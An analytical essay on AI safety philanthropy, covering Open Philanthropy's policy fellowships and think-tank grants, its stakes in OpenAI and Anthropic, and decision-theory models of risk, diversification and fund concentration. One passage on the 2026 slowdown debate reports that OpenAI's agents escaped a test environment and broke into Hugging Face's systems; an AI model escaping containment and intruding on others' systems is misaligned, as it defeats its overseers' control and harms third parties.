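The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays technology specialists to work temporarily in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy provided its first $2.9 million, and Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries. Horizon has placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats.

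A few million dollars can have a large effect in Congress, where few staff have technical expertise. A 2023 Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, found Horizon fellows in the offices of the three senators leading Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation. Another fellow worked for Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to need a licence for advanced AI.

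Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that everyone who had finished the Horizon fellowship by then had stayed in policy or public service. A later advertisement, Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), reports that over 90% of fellows moved into full-time policy and government roles. As with MATS, some would have had similar careers anyway.

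Open Philanthropy gave much larger sums to think tanks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $55 million before its 2019 launch and $42 million in 2021. RAND received $15.5 million in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. That October, its chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming White House action on AI.

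Funded experts were clearly reaching lawmakers. RAND's Jeff Alstott circulated a plan for licensing AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. After he testified to a Senate panel, Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

Critics quoted by Politico worried about this influence. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said that a focus on extinction could distract Congress from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. She also thought that licensing would protect companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which had financial and personal ties to Dustin Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on laws in which their backers had a stake.

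Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that rules for the most advanced models would impose costs mainly on the largest companies and so help smaller ones. He also denied that money motivated the group's funders or grantees. RAND said its donors couldn't influence its conclusions. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship had no policy goals and didn't select people for their beliefs about AI risk.

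Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and didn't expect a particular worldview. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some fellows doubted effective altruism or export controls. Some fellows have also published essays against heavy regulation of AI. So the programme may attract people who are worried about AI without giving Open Philanthropy much control over what they do.

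It is harder to show that any of this changed a law. Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and later introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of advanced chips. His office didn't respond when asked whether the fellow had helped. But national security hawks also wanted tighter chip controls, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had publicly supported licensing, so both ideas had powerful backers outside the network. In 2026 Leicht still described Congress as "nowhere to be seen" on AI policy. The network seems to have influenced congressional staff discussions more than the laws Congress passed.

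### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. In return, Holden Karnofsky joined the board and, with one other member, was to oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy explained in *OpenAI general support* (2017) that it mainly wanted a close partnership with a leading AI developer, and that the money was a minor part of the case. It reasoned that if AI transformed society within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

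Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and encourage research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) counted Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI as larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if OpenAI didn't need the money, it must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's approval of it as a safety-minded organisation.

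OpenAI confirmed in 2018 that Karnofsky was on its board, but what he achieved there is much less clear. A commenter on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* says Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but warns that it is hard to tell what difference any board member makes. Open Philanthropy had planned to review after three years whether its involvement was "tangibly helping" OpenAI become a positive force for safety.

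The same commenter thinks OpenAI would have existed without the grant. In this account, Altman was extending a friendly invitation more than asking for rescue. OpenAI also had other significant funding, and by 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion, more than 400 times the grant. OpenAI would therefore probably have become a leading company anyway, so the grant deserves little of the blame for any harm OpenAI does.

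But if OpenAI could easily do without the money, it also had less reason to listen to Karnofsky. If Open Philanthropy's approval helped OpenAI recruit researchers who would otherwise have stayed away, as Hoffman described, that may have been the grant's largest effect.

The network's money may have mattered more to Anthropic. Moskovitz joined its $124 million funding round in 2021, when the company was new, and FTX later invested $500 million. Tuna told Forbes India that the couple had backed both companies "before it was obvious" that they would make money, which suggests that other investors might have hesitated. In 2023 Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser was one of Anthropic's four directors. The investments and board seat weren't grants, so they don't appear in the totals for AI safety philanthropy.

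### Did the network speed up AI?

The Economist's editorial argues that effective altruists helped start OpenAI and Anthropic so that people who understood the dangers would control the technology, but that the extra competition "probably accelerated AI's progress". Karnofsky accepts that faster progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare.

The strength of this charge depends on what OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders would otherwise have done. DeepMind was already one of the world's leading AI developers in 2017. If the founders had joined it, the same ideas might have appeared almost as quickly. But with two fewer rivals, every company might have faced less pressure to release its next model.

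The leader of an AI company also has unusual power to argue for restraint. When Dario Amodei published an essay in September 2026 calling for a slower pace, Altman, Elon Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed it within hours. The director of a small research charity would probably not have had that response. The endorsements will have achieved very little if the companies keep racing, but if they slow down, the field might regain some of the time it lost because of Anthropic.

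### Was the call for a slowdown a coordinated campaign?

The network's influence became a political issue in the autumn of 2026. A White House memo attacked effective altruism as "globalist" and sectarian, according to an Axios report summarised in Yáñez-Richards's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused groups tied to the movement of forming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that was pushing for tougher regulation (Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026)). Some critics on the left also consider the movement powerful. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* describes a coalition with substantial financial, media and lobbying power, built partly on support from Silicon Valley billionaires.

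The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* tries to document a plan. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 1,300 employees of AI companies then signed an open letter calling for slower development. The student publication linked effective altruism to two nonprofits behind the letter and to several experts who investigated the attack, citing their funders, former jobs and friends.

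These links are weak evidence of a plan. When one funder supplies about 70% of a field's specialist funding, almost any group of experts in the field will have links to it, whether or not anyone coordinated them. The article's best clue is the timing of the publicity about Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about AI. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his own announcement. Somebody clearly arranged the publicity in advance, but that could have been Coxon himself, and the timing isn't evidence that the funders were involved.

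A more modest explanation fits the same facts. The funders had no part in the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, but they had spent years paying for investigators and advocacy groups, so experts were ready to explain the attack when people became interested. That could be a large influence on public debate even if nobody planned a campaign.

The movement's defenders have mostly answered other questions, and their replies don't show that the AI funders lack influence. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that for many years global health had received much more of the movement's money than AI. The philosopher Peter Singer argues in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that the Trump administration misunderstands a movement that aims to save lives and prevent catastrophes.

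Some supporters make even bolder claims about the network's influence. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended one of the movement's conferences, said that without its pioneers "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously". Supporters have a reason to exaggerate this influence because they want credit for it, and so do opponents, who want people to fear it.

Political influence can also backfire. The Pentagon has adopted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism", so officials could now be less willing to use a test or hire a fellow connected to these funders. Leicht warns that spending on AI politics creates opponents when it is too narrow and visible, and says high-profile spending by the industry has already led some candidates to avoid the subject.

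### Why can't anyone measure the change in risk?

Researchers can't compare the world with one that didn't receive the grants, the way a medical trial compares patients who received a drug with patients who didn't. They also have no past rate to compare with, because the catastrophe the grants are meant to prevent hasn't happened.

Suppose the funders lowered the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 9%. By the usual standards of a medical trial, even a perfect experiment would need about 13,500 worlds with the funding and 13,500 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

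We would learn very little about the grants' effect from seeing whether a catastrophe happens, because the chance of avoiding one is only slightly higher with the funding (91%) than without it (90%).

Researchers can measure some earlier steps, such as whether an institute adopts a test or a fellow takes a government job. But they have to guess whether each step raises or lowers the risk, and by how much. Expert forecasts can organise these guesses, but experts could agree closely because they share the same mistaken theory of how AI will go wrong.

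### A simple model of the combined effect

A simple model at least makes the guesses visible:

fall in risk = baseline risk × share the work can affect × effectiveness.

The baseline is the chance of a catastrophe if these funders gave nothing and everyone else responded as they normally would. The share is the part of that risk that funded work could influence. It would include the risk of a company releasing a dangerous model because nobody tested it properly, but perhaps not the risk from a secret military project. Effectiveness is the fraction of that share the work removes, and it is negative if the work increases the risk.

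Suppose the baseline is 10%, funded work can affect a fifth of it, and the work removes 5% of that fifth. Then

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001,

so the risk falls by 0.1 percentage points, from 10% to 9.9%. The table varies all three inputs, none of which comes from data. The last column assumes that the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive.

| Baseline risk | Share affected | Effectiveness | Fall in risk (percentage points) | Lives saved on average |
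|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 5% | 1% | 0.0005 | 40,000 |
| 10% | 20% | 5% | 0.1 | 8 million |
| 30% | 50% | 20% | 3 | 240 million |
| 10% | 20% | −5% | −0.1 | −8 million |

The largest benefit is 6,000 times the smallest, and a reasonable person could defend the inputs behind either. Every row is consistent with Coefficient supplying 70% of the field's money. Even in the most hopeful row, a 27% chance of catastrophe remains, so the funders would have done enormous good without coming close to solving the problem.

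The choice of inputs also determines whether AI safety looks like a good use of money. Singer reports that donors have given over $2.6 billion to GiveWell's recommended charities, money that GiveWell expects to save more than 340,000 lives. That is roughly $7,600 per life. If one year's $1.8 billion for AI safety produced the 0.1-point fall, it would save lives at an average cost of about $220 each. If it produced only the smallest fall in the table, the cost would be about $45,000 per life.

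These figures leave out future generations, which many of the funders care about a great deal. But there is good reason to be wary even of this narrower calculation because, as the Economist's editorial argues, extinction is so terrible that a tiny guessed probability can outweigh the needs of people suffering now. The estimate of eight million lives is no more reliable than the guess that the work removes 5% of a fifth of the risk.

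The funders might also be unsure whether their work helps. Keep the 10% baseline and the one-fifth share, and suppose there is a 60% chance that the work removes a tenth of that part of the risk, a 30% chance that it does nothing, and a 10% chance that it adds a fifth. Its average effectiveness is

0.6 × 10% − 0.1 × 20% = 4%,

so the risk falls by 0.08 points on average. If the chance of doing harm is 30% instead, and the chance of doing nothing is 10%, the average benefit disappears. A funder with these beliefs would need to know quite a lot about possible backfires before she could even say that the whole programme was worthwhile.

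The accusation that the network accelerated AI needs another term, because faster development could raise the whole baseline and not just the part that safety work can affect. Let h be the proportion by which early support for AI companies raised it. The risk is then

10% × (1 + h) × (1 − 0.20 × 0.05).

This equals the original 10% if h is about 1%. So if backing OpenAI and Anthropic raised the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to just over 10.1%, it would cancel the benefit of safety work that removes 5% of a fifth of the risk. If safety work were as effective as in the table's most hopeful row, the companies would have to raise the baseline by about 11% to cancel it.

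## How cautious should the funders be once they are counted together?

If AI safety's main funders treated the $1.8 billion they expected to give in 2026 as a single fund, they would have good reason not to stake all of it on one company's shares. It is less obvious that they should avoid speculative research, because they could still pay for other projects after one failed, which they couldn't do if they lost the whole fund.

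### Betting the whole fund

Take a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the fund and a 49% chance of wiping it out. The average result of one round is 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 times the original money. If the funders stake everything ten times in a row, they end up on average with

1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22 times what they started with.

But they keep anything at all only if they win every round, and the chance of that is

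0.51¹⁰ ≈ 0.12%, or about 1 in 840.

In that one case they would have 1,024 times their original money, about $1.8 trillion. A funder who ranks bets by expected money would play all ten rounds, which is roughly what Bankman-Fried's stated views imply. But the entire gain comes from a case in which AI safety has far more money than it could use well, and that should matter to anyone who cares about what the money does.

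With logarithmic returns, the fund should stake only 2% of its money each round, which is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. It would gain only 0.4% on average over ten rounds, but even ten straight losses would leave it with 82% of its money. If returns diminish much more slowly, with g at 0.38, the best stake is still only about 5%. As with the one-sixth stake on the shared coin, the fund should risk only part of its money even though the bet is good.

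Separate coins don't solve this by themselves. If 1,000 equal donors each staked everything on their own coin for ten rounds, on average about one would have any money left, and there is a 30% chance that nobody would. If they instead shared their winnings equally after every round, the group would finish with about 1.22 times its original money, give or take 0.12.

Funders can be cautious with money even if they don't dislike risk to the world, which is why Trammell separates financial risk aversion from moral risk aversion. Someone could accept a 51% chance of doubling everything good in the world and still refuse to bet her foundation on the same odds, because twice the money would do less than twice the good.

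### How much of the fund should be in risky assets?

People who recommend bold investing for philanthropists often rely on a formula that the economist Robert Merton published in 1969:

share of the fund in risky assets = extra expected return / (g × variance of the return).

Trammell uses round figures of 6% a year for shares and 1% for bonds, with a standard deviation of 14% for shares. The answer then depends on how quickly returns to giving diminish:

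| g | Recommended holding of shares |
|---:|---:|
| 0.38 | 670% of the fund |
| 1 | 255% |
| 2 | 128% |
| 4.25 | 60% |

Anything over 100% means borrowing to buy shares. Hardly any foundations do this, and Trammell thinks their caution is more sensible than the formula implies. The formula does not account for sudden crashes in share prices being much more common than equally large jumps, and it assumes that the fund can freely change its spending every year.

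Charities can't do that. A group that loses a grant may have to move to a smaller office, and its former staff may lose months finding other useful work. Suppose a research group can spend $1 million a year for four years or alternate between $0.4 million and $1.6 million. If each change wastes a quarter of the amount by which the budget moves, the alternating budget wastes

3 × ¼ × $1.2 million = $0.9 million

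out of $4 million. A steady income is better here even if every dollar of useful spending does the same amount of good.

Trammell's model of independent safeguards also gives a value for g when a cause is trying to prevent a catastrophe. Let b be the risk if nobody spends anything, and let each unit of spending multiply the remaining risk by p. After x units, the chance of avoiding the catastrophe is 1 − b × pˣ, and

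g = x × ln(1/p) = ln(original risk / remaining risk).

If the funders have cut the risk from 10% to 9.9%, g is only about 0.01, so they should be almost risk-neutral about money even if nobody else funds the cause. If they have cut it from 10% to 1%, g is 2.3 and they should be quite cautious. On this model, the size of the fund relative to the problem matters more than its share of the field.

That would be a strong argument for boldness if the model were realistic, but the model assumes that the thousandth project is as good as the first. AI safety has a limited number of strong teams and of people who can evaluate them, so g is probably much higher than 0.01 over the next few years. One commenter called the model totally unrealistic. Trammell replied that he meant it only to illustrate that g could be high or low, which it does.

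A funder who can move money between causes has more reason to take risks. In the earlier example, a coin flip between nothing and $2 million did 8 units of good on average, because the second million did only 6. If the funder can instead spend the second million on global health and do 7 units of good there, the average rises to 8.5. Trammell finds that this flexibility can easily cut g by more than half, and the Coefficient researcher who replied to him thinks he should give it even more weight.

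Flexibility helps the funder more than the grantees, though. Good Ventures can respond to a crash by cutting its weakest grants in every cause, and some of those may go to AI safety groups that have no other source of funding. A fund restricted to AI safety has no other causes to cut, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

Another dispute is whether the prospect of future donations justifies taking more investment risk now. A young worker can invest her savings boldly because most of her lifetime income will come from wages, which are fairly steady. Some writers compare a growing philanthropic movement to her, because most of its money hasn't arrived yet. Trammell objects that future donations are much less reliable than wages, since causes go out of fashion and many of effective altruism's new donors are technology founders. One commenter answered that if the movement fades because its ideas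 turn out to be bad, its lack of money won't matter much. But Trammell's objection seems stronger for AI safety, because the field could also lose donors if AI shares crash, and its projects might be just as valuable afterwards.

He also shows how other donors can balance a few risky fortunes. Suppose a cause's ideal portfolio is 60% shares and 40% bonds, but some of its donors own start-ups that rise and fall twice as much as ordinary shares. If the start-ups make up 30% of the donors' combined wealth, they already carry all the market risk the group wants. The other donors should hold only bonds. (The group might accept slightly more risk if the start-ups had unusually high expected returns.)

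Trammell's best guess, held with wide uncertainty, is that philanthropists should take about as much investment risk as ordinary foundations do. His impression is that large American foundations hold roughly 70% in public and private shares, 10% in cash and bonds and 20% in other investments. The Coefficient researcher shared his general caution about investments. Support for more risk came from the reader who had argued that philanthropists' needs follow the markets only loosely. Even the case for more risk gives little support to AI safety funders' position, because a portfolio with half its money in Anthropic is far riskier than a broad mix of shares, and nobody in the debate argued for holding one.

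### Does a large funder need safer grants?

Expected utility theory ranks acts by the average value of their possible outcomes, so cutting the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point is worth the same whether it takes a $10,000 gift or a billion-dollar programme. A guaranteed cut from 10% to 9% is as good as a 50% chance of a cut to 8% that otherwise leaves the risk at 10%. The combined fund's size makes both options more important but doesn't change how they compare.

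A large funder can still have reasons for restraint that a small one lacks. If it puts all its money into one programme, it will use up the programme's best opportunities. It may also do more harm per dollar when it is wrong. If a donor with 1% of the field's money backs a misguided policy, other funders can pay for the research that exposes the mistake, but critics may struggle to find support if the donor has 70%.

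For example, let a policy programme have an 80% chance of doing 10 units of good for every $100 million. If the programme is misguided, the first $100 million does 10 units of harm, the second does 30 and the third does 50, because opposing groups have less and less money. The average results are

first $100 million: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 units

second: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 units

third: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 units.

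A risk-neutral funder should stop after $200 million. A donor with $10,000 needs only to ask how much the others have already spent.

### What if bad outcomes deserve extra weight?

Some philosophers think a reasonable person can care about risk in a way that expected utility theory doesn't allow. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher. She can visit a reserve where she will certainly see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The risky reserve offers 50 on average, but it seems sensible for her to choose the certain 49. Diminishing returns can't explain this choice, because each new species gives her the same pleasure however many she has seen.

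Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility can explain it. For a choice with two possible outcomes,

value = worse outcome + R(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome).

Here p is the chance of the better outcome, and R is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. If R(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If R(p) = p¹·⁵, the better outcome gets less weight, and Sheila's gamble is worth only about 35 birds to her. With more than two outcomes, the theory starts with the worst and adds each improvement, weighted by R of the chance of doing at least that well.

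This kind of caution can make safety work look better. Suppose survival is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0. With the exponent at 1.5, the future is worth 0.9¹·⁵ ≈ 0.854 at a 10% risk of catastrophe and 0.91¹·⁵ ≈ 0.868 at a 9% risk. Cutting the risk by that percentage point is worth about 0.014, over 40% more than it is to a risk-neutral person. But the funder would still be indifferent between the certain cut to 9% and the even chance of 8% or 10%, because under this theory only the overall chance of a catastrophe matters.

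Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* reports similar results from more detailed models. It distinguishes three kinds of risk aversion: wanting to avoid the worst states of the world, wanting one's own actions to make a difference, and disliking unknown probabilities. If the benefits of preventing a catastrophe last 10,000 to 100,000 years, the modelled projects to reduce existential risk do at least five times as much good per dollar as the best alternatives. This holds for both a risk-neutral donor and one who gives the worst outcomes extra weight.

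A donor who wants to make a difference herself gets a very different answer. Even a slight aversion to making no difference makes the riskier projects look worse than doing nothing. Suppose she would give up saving ten people for certain only if she had at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000, where a risk-neutral person would require just over 1%. She would reject every existential-risk project in the study. Strong aversion to unknown probabilities also weighs heavily against the riskier projects, though less so against those with a good chance of working and a low chance of backfiring. Rethink Priorities describes its models as works in progress, and the results depend heavily on guesses about how long the benefits last.

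### Could caution favour extinction?

Pettigrew builds a disturbing argument on the fact that extinction isn't necessarily the worst outcome. His model has four possible futures and measures value in years of human life at an extraordinarily high level of happiness.

| Future | Chance | Value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁹ |
| Middling | About 99% | 10¹¹ |
| Extinction within a century | 1% | 10⁴ |
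| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10¹⁹ |

A donor can raise or lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the chances of the other futures adjust in proportion. (The manuscript's text gives 1 in 10,000, but its formulas use the smaller figure.) Under expected utility theory, lowering the chance of extinction is worth about a billion units, since a long happy future is 100 times as likely as a long miserable one.

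With Buchak's theory and an exponent of 1.5, the weight on the long happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, and the weight on the long miserable future rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 6.7 million. Misery then counts for nearly five times as much as happiness, so the donor should prefer to make extinction more likely. This attitude isn't extreme by Buchak's standards. She thinks caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible results as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable, but an exponent of 1.5 gives the worse half less than twice the weight.

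Pettigrew doesn't conclude that anyone should work towards extinction. He recognises that many readers will take the result as a reason to reject the moral assumptions behind it, and he stays neutral about what to conclude.

But this result depends heavily on his probabilities. With them, the donor starts to prefer extinction at an exponent of about 1.4. If the chance of the long miserable future were 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 10 million, the donor would not prefer extinction at any moderate exponent. Nobody has good evidence for either probability.

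Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, make a more practical objection. Someone who fears a long miserable future could work to prevent its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to reduce the chance of misery by making a good or middling future more likely than to reduce it by the same amount by making extinction more likely. They also doubt that extinction could come about peacefully, and trying to cause it through war or environmental collapse might make a miserable future more likely. This is a reason for AI safety funders to work on preventing the use of AI to create a permanent dictatorship, as well as on preventing extinction.

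### Whose attitude to risk should count?

The funders' decisions could affect everyone, so perhaps they shouldn't rely on their own attitude to risk. Pettigrew imagines eight roped hikers near a summit. The leader can't consult the others before deciding whether to continue, and if she falls, they will all be badly hurt. Five would accept the danger and three would not. He thinks she should turn back, because when a decision could seriously harm people, the more cautious among them deserve extra weight. If he is right, even a funder who likes risk should make cautious choices for humanity.

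Buchak goes further and thinks that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as if they had the most cautious reasonable attitude. Pettigrew finds this too strict, since a government may reasonably build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable citizens think the dangers outweigh the benefits.

Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that respect for people's attitudes doesn't support the conclusion about extinction. His example has two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who each have 5 units of welfare. A coin flip would give one of them 11 and the other nothing. Their total would rise from 10 to 11 for certain, so someone who cares only about total welfare should flip the coin, however cautious she is. But if both people have the risk function R(p) = p², each values the flip at only

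0.5² × 11 = 2.75 units,

so both would refuse it. To respect their attitudes, we have to look at the risk from each person's point of view before combining the results. Pettigrew does the opposite, because he combines everyone's attitudes and then applies them to total welfare. He can defend this as a way to pursue the best total, Mogensen says, but not as a way to respect what people would accept for themselves.

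The attitudes of people who may never exist are even harder to respect. Mogensen argues that a gamble has no defined value for someone who doesn't exist in some of its outcomes. Considering only people who are certain to exist would leave out almost everyone in the distant future. He tests one way of including the others and finds that it can rank an option lower just because the option adds a person with a life worth living.

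Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that a choice can determine what attitudes to risk future people have. In their example, a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties or her settled thirties. The earlier child would face an uncertain life and grow up cautious, while the later child would have a secure but merely satisfactory life and grow up to love risk. Whichever she chooses, she will have chosen wrongly if she defers to the attitudes of the child she has. They think a simpler principle explains the case of the hikers, which is that the leader shouldn't expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent.

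That principle seems more useful to funders than any of the formulas. It gives them a reason to be careful about projects that could make the world more dangerous, such as support for a new AI company, but little reason to avoid research that will probably fail harmlessly. It also applies to small donors, although a large funder is more likely to be able to create such a danger alone.

### Why should a risk-neutral funder spread its bets?

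Suppose there are five approaches to making AI safe, each with a 20% chance of working, and a small trial will show whether an approach works. A funder has $10 million for trials this year and $100 million to spend next year. If an approach works, each million spent on it does one unit of good.

If the funder tries only one approach, it will continue with that approach if the trial succeeds and otherwise pick another one blindly. Next year's money then does, on average,

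0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 100 = 36 units.

If it tries all five and their results are independent, it has a 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% chance of finding at least one that works, so next year's money produces about 67 units on average. The trials produce 2 units on average in both cases, so even a funder who doesn't mind risk should try all five.

The benefit disappears if all five approaches depend on the same theory, because they would then work or fail together. Next year's money would achieve only 20 units on average, however the funder divided the trials. The benefit is also smaller if nobody can tell whether a trial succeeded, which is a common problem in AI safety.

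Independent judges can raise expected value too, because they make different mistakes. But they also create a danger, which *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes. Suppose several well-meaning people can each take an action that would affect everyone. If each follows her own judgement, the action will happen more often than it should, because only one person has to go ahead. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem in auctions, where the winner may well have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

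In this example, five funders consider the same two projects, one good and one harmful. Each funder has a 60% chance of approving the good project and a 10% chance of approving the harmful one, and their mistakes are independent. The good project does 10 units of good. The last two columns show the average result if the harmful project does 10 or 50 units of harm.

| Approvals needed | Good project goes ahead | Harmful project goes ahead | Result if harm is 10 | Result if harm is 50 |
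|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The only funder's | 60% | 10% | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Any one of five | 99% | 41% | 5.8 | −10.6 |
| Two of five | 91% | 8% | 8.3 | 5.1 |
| Three of five | 68% | 0.9% | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| All five | 8% | 0.001% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

When any one of the five can act alone, the most optimistic funder decides, and the harmful project has a 41% chance of going ahead. Requiring two approvals does better than a single funder on both projects. If the possible harm is very large, requiring three approvals is worth the loss of more good projects. If all five must approve, almost no project goes ahead.

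If the five funders always made the same mistakes, every row would match the top one. AI safety's funders share an outlook, so the field has some protection from the curse, but they also lack the independent second opinion that makes the "two of five" rule work so well.

The published version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), proposes a principle that would discourage people from acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that even the 2016 paper concedes that historical experience doesn't support this principle. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is a counterexample within AI safety. It backed technical research before Coefficient was ready to do so on a large scale, but might have waited under a strict rule of conformity.

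The funders could apply the rule only where the curse is a real danger. A research project that wastes $200,000 doesn't stop anyone else from funding better work, so one enthusiastic funder should be enough. A project that might publish a dangerous technique or provoke a political backlash could damage the whole field, and other funders can't undo that by withholding their money. For those projects, a funder could ask at least one independent evaluator for approval.

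### Practical measures and their costs

The most obvious safeguards deal with different risks, and some of them make another risk worse.

| Measure | Risk it mainly reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on one funder's share of a group's budget | Losing a major funder | Groups turn down useful money |
| Matching grants | Dependence on one funder | Outside donors follow the matching funder's choices |
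| Independent advisers | Shared mistakes about projects | More staff, slower decisions and more chances for a harmful project |
| Reserves | Sudden cuts | Less money for grants now |
| Selling concentrated shares | A crash in one company or industry | Lost gains if the shares rise |

A limit on one funder's share helps only if a group can survive the loss of that share. Suppose each funder has an independent 20% chance of leaving. A group with one funder has a 20% chance of losing everything, while a group with two equal funders has a 4% chance. But if the group needs three-quarters of its budget to stay open, losing either of two funders will close it, which has a 36% chance of happening. With four equal funders, it can lose one and stay open, and the chance of closing falls to 18%. A group that moves from one funder to two may therefore need a reserve to be any safer. If its funders all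 own the same stocks, they may all leave at once, so even four may not help much.

Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered formal matches, adding a dollar for each dollar a grantee raises elsewhere. This gives the grantee a strong reason to find other donors. But a donor who gives because of the match is probably choosing from groups that Coefficient already likes, so the match diversifies the sources of money more than the judgement about where it goes. Like the implicit match, it can also make a fall in outside donations worse for the grantee, because Coefficient's contribution falls too. Coefficient could limit this by guaranteeing a basic grant for several years and matching only money from new donors.

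Independent advisers do more to spread the judgement, but they need freedom to disagree. One reader of Trammell's essay warned that advisers have reasons to stay close to consensus. An adviser may lose her job if an unusual recommendation goes badly, but she can blame bad luck if a conventional one does. Donors who want independent advice should therefore judge advisers over many grants, using the reasons and forecasts they gave beforehand.

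Publishing those reasons would help outsiders catch mistakes. Stein (2023), in *When We Don't Know What We Owe*, considers transparency and public justification a check on donors' power that traditional philanthropy lacks. He adds that whether the check works is an empirical question, and that people who make decisions in a faulty way will probably justify them in a faulty way too. Published reasons are more useful when outsiders have the time and money to challenge them.

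Reserves protect against sudden cuts whatever the cause, but it matters who holds them. A year's spending in a grantee's own account is available even if the funder changes its mind. The same money in the funder's account can go to whichever group needs it most, but no grantee can count on it. Either way, the reserve should be in cash or something very close to it, because even US government bonds as a whole lost about 13% in 2022, as another commenter pointed out. But the money does no good while it waits, which could be serious if the next two years are the most important for AI safety.

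Selling concentrated shares attacks the largest resource risk directly. Suppose the combined fund has half its wealth in Anthropic shares, with a yearly standard deviation of 60%, and half in an unrelated mix of assets with one of 20%. As a share of the fund, the yearly cost of the risk is about ½ × g × variance. With g at 1, that is

½ × (0.3² + 0.1²) = 5.0%.

If the funders reduce the Anthropic shares to 10% of the fund, the cost falls to

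½ × (0.06² + 0.18²) = 1.8%.

They gain 3.2% of the fund a year by selling shares worth 40% of it, so selling is worthwhile unless they expect Anthropic shares to beat the other assets by more than 3.2 / 0.4 = 8 percentage points a year. The threshold is about 3 points with g at 0.38 and 16 with g at 2.

Some donors do expect returns that high, because they think investors still underestimate AI. They might be right, but people who share that belief also tend to work in the industry and own its shares, so they would all lose a great deal together if they were wrong. Mission hedging is a better reason to keep some of the shares. The funders could also buy put options, which pay out when a share price falls. The funders would still gain from a boom, but they would have to pay for the protection every year.

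The first donor to sell does the most good. With g at 1 and half the fund's wealth in Anthropic, moving another dollar out is worthwhile unless the shares will beat the other assets by about 16 percentage points a year. The benefit shrinks with each sale and reaches zero when Anthropic makes up 10% of the fund. Employees who can't sell until spring 2027 can't reduce this risk themselves, but donors with no AI shares can help balance it across the field by keeping their own savings in conservative investments.
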